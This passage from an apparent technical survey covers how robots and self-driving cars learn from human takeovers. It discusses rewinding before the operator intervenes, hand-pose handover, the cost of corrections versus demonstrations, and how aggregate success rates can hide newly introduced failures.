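The study also measured how smoothly the car drove, which most other studies in this section did not. The car's comfort score, where higher is smoother, was 20.4 before it learned from takeovers and 22.9 afterward. An older driving model with the same type of vision system scored 46.0 but finished only 15% of the routes successfully. Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute their car's low comfort score to necessary braking and evasive maneuvers. Copying the takeovers was not the cause, since the score was already low before the car had seen any.

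With human drivers, some of the comparisons would favor the worse action, because people's corrections aren't always better than the learner's own actions, as the *Q-OIL* user study found. The comparisons also begin after the trouble has started, so they teach the car how to leave a bad state but don't directly discourage the steering that led there.

### Rewinding before the human acts

An engineer can also make the takeover start from an earlier position. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a two-armed robot that handles a marker pen with humanlike hands. The system stores the robot's positions from the last five seconds. When the operator sees that the robot is about to fail, they pick a moment from those five seconds, and the robot moves back to its position at that moment before they take over.

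After rewinding, the operator shows how to avoid the failure instead of how to escape it, and this is closer to what they would have done from the start. RaC's operators also go back first, but they steer the robot themselves, and that motion becomes training data. Rewinding gives the robot an example of the better action but less training in how to back out.

The system also deals with an error specific to robot hands. If the operator's fingers are in a different position from the robot's at takeover, the robot's hand jumps, and the first recorded movements show the operator matching its pose. To prevent this, a display helps the operator line up their hand before takeover, and the software shifts control to them gradually over two seconds. During those two seconds, the log stores the operator's own command instead of the blended one.

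Zhu and colleagues trained a policy for each task on 200 demonstrations, then compared adding 50 or 100 corrections with adding the same number of demonstrations. Corrections gave higher success across the four tasks where takeovers were possible. On the hardest, passing the pen from one hand to the other, success rose from 10% to 65% after 50 corrections and to 70% after 100. But 100 corrections took about 3.9 hours of work and 100 demonstrations only 2.0, so comparing equal numbers favors corrections. Like Sirius, the method gave takeovers extra weight, drawing half of each training batch from the newest corrections. The researchers did not test the effect of rewinding separately.

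Rewinding the robot doesn't return its surroundings to their earlier state. The researchers couldn't use takeovers on a fifth task, turning the pen within one hand, because they had no way to restore the pen's position. A car on a real road has the same problem, since the surrounding traffic can't return to where it was five seconds ago. A simulator can restore everything, but the driver then knows what is about to go wrong and may drive more cautiously than usual. If a mistake began more than five seconds before the takeover, rewinding five seconds also doesn't fully undo it.

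### Checking for lost skills

Of the experiments described here, *EgoRecovery* gives the clearest separate results for ordinary starts and failures. The success rates for intervention weighted regression, Sirius and the rewinding system, and the route scores for TakeAD, come from complete attempts at a task, so they can rise even if ordinary behavior gets worse.

Suppose a robot completes a task without a mistake in 60% of attempts and recovers from half of its mistakes. It succeeds in 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 80% of attempts. After training on takeovers, it completes the task without a mistake in only 40% of attempts but recovers from 80% of its mistakes, so it succeeds in 40% + 0.8 × 60% = 88%. Its success rate has risen, but it now makes mistakes in 60% of attempts instead of 40%. To notice this, an engineer has to count the attempts that needed no recovery.

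An overall improvement can also hide losses in particular situations. Zhang tested both policies on the same 100 scenes, and training on recoveries raised the number of successes from 78 to 88. It fixed 18 failures but caused eight new ones. Zhang's test shows that this net gain could still be due to chance (p = 0.08), and each policy was trained only once.

Zhang recommends testing policies both from ordinary starts and from a separate set of failures, and reporting both the failures that training fixed and the cases where the policy used to succeed but now fails. The study tested only ordinary starts, so it can't show whether the policy also became better at recovering from a given failure.
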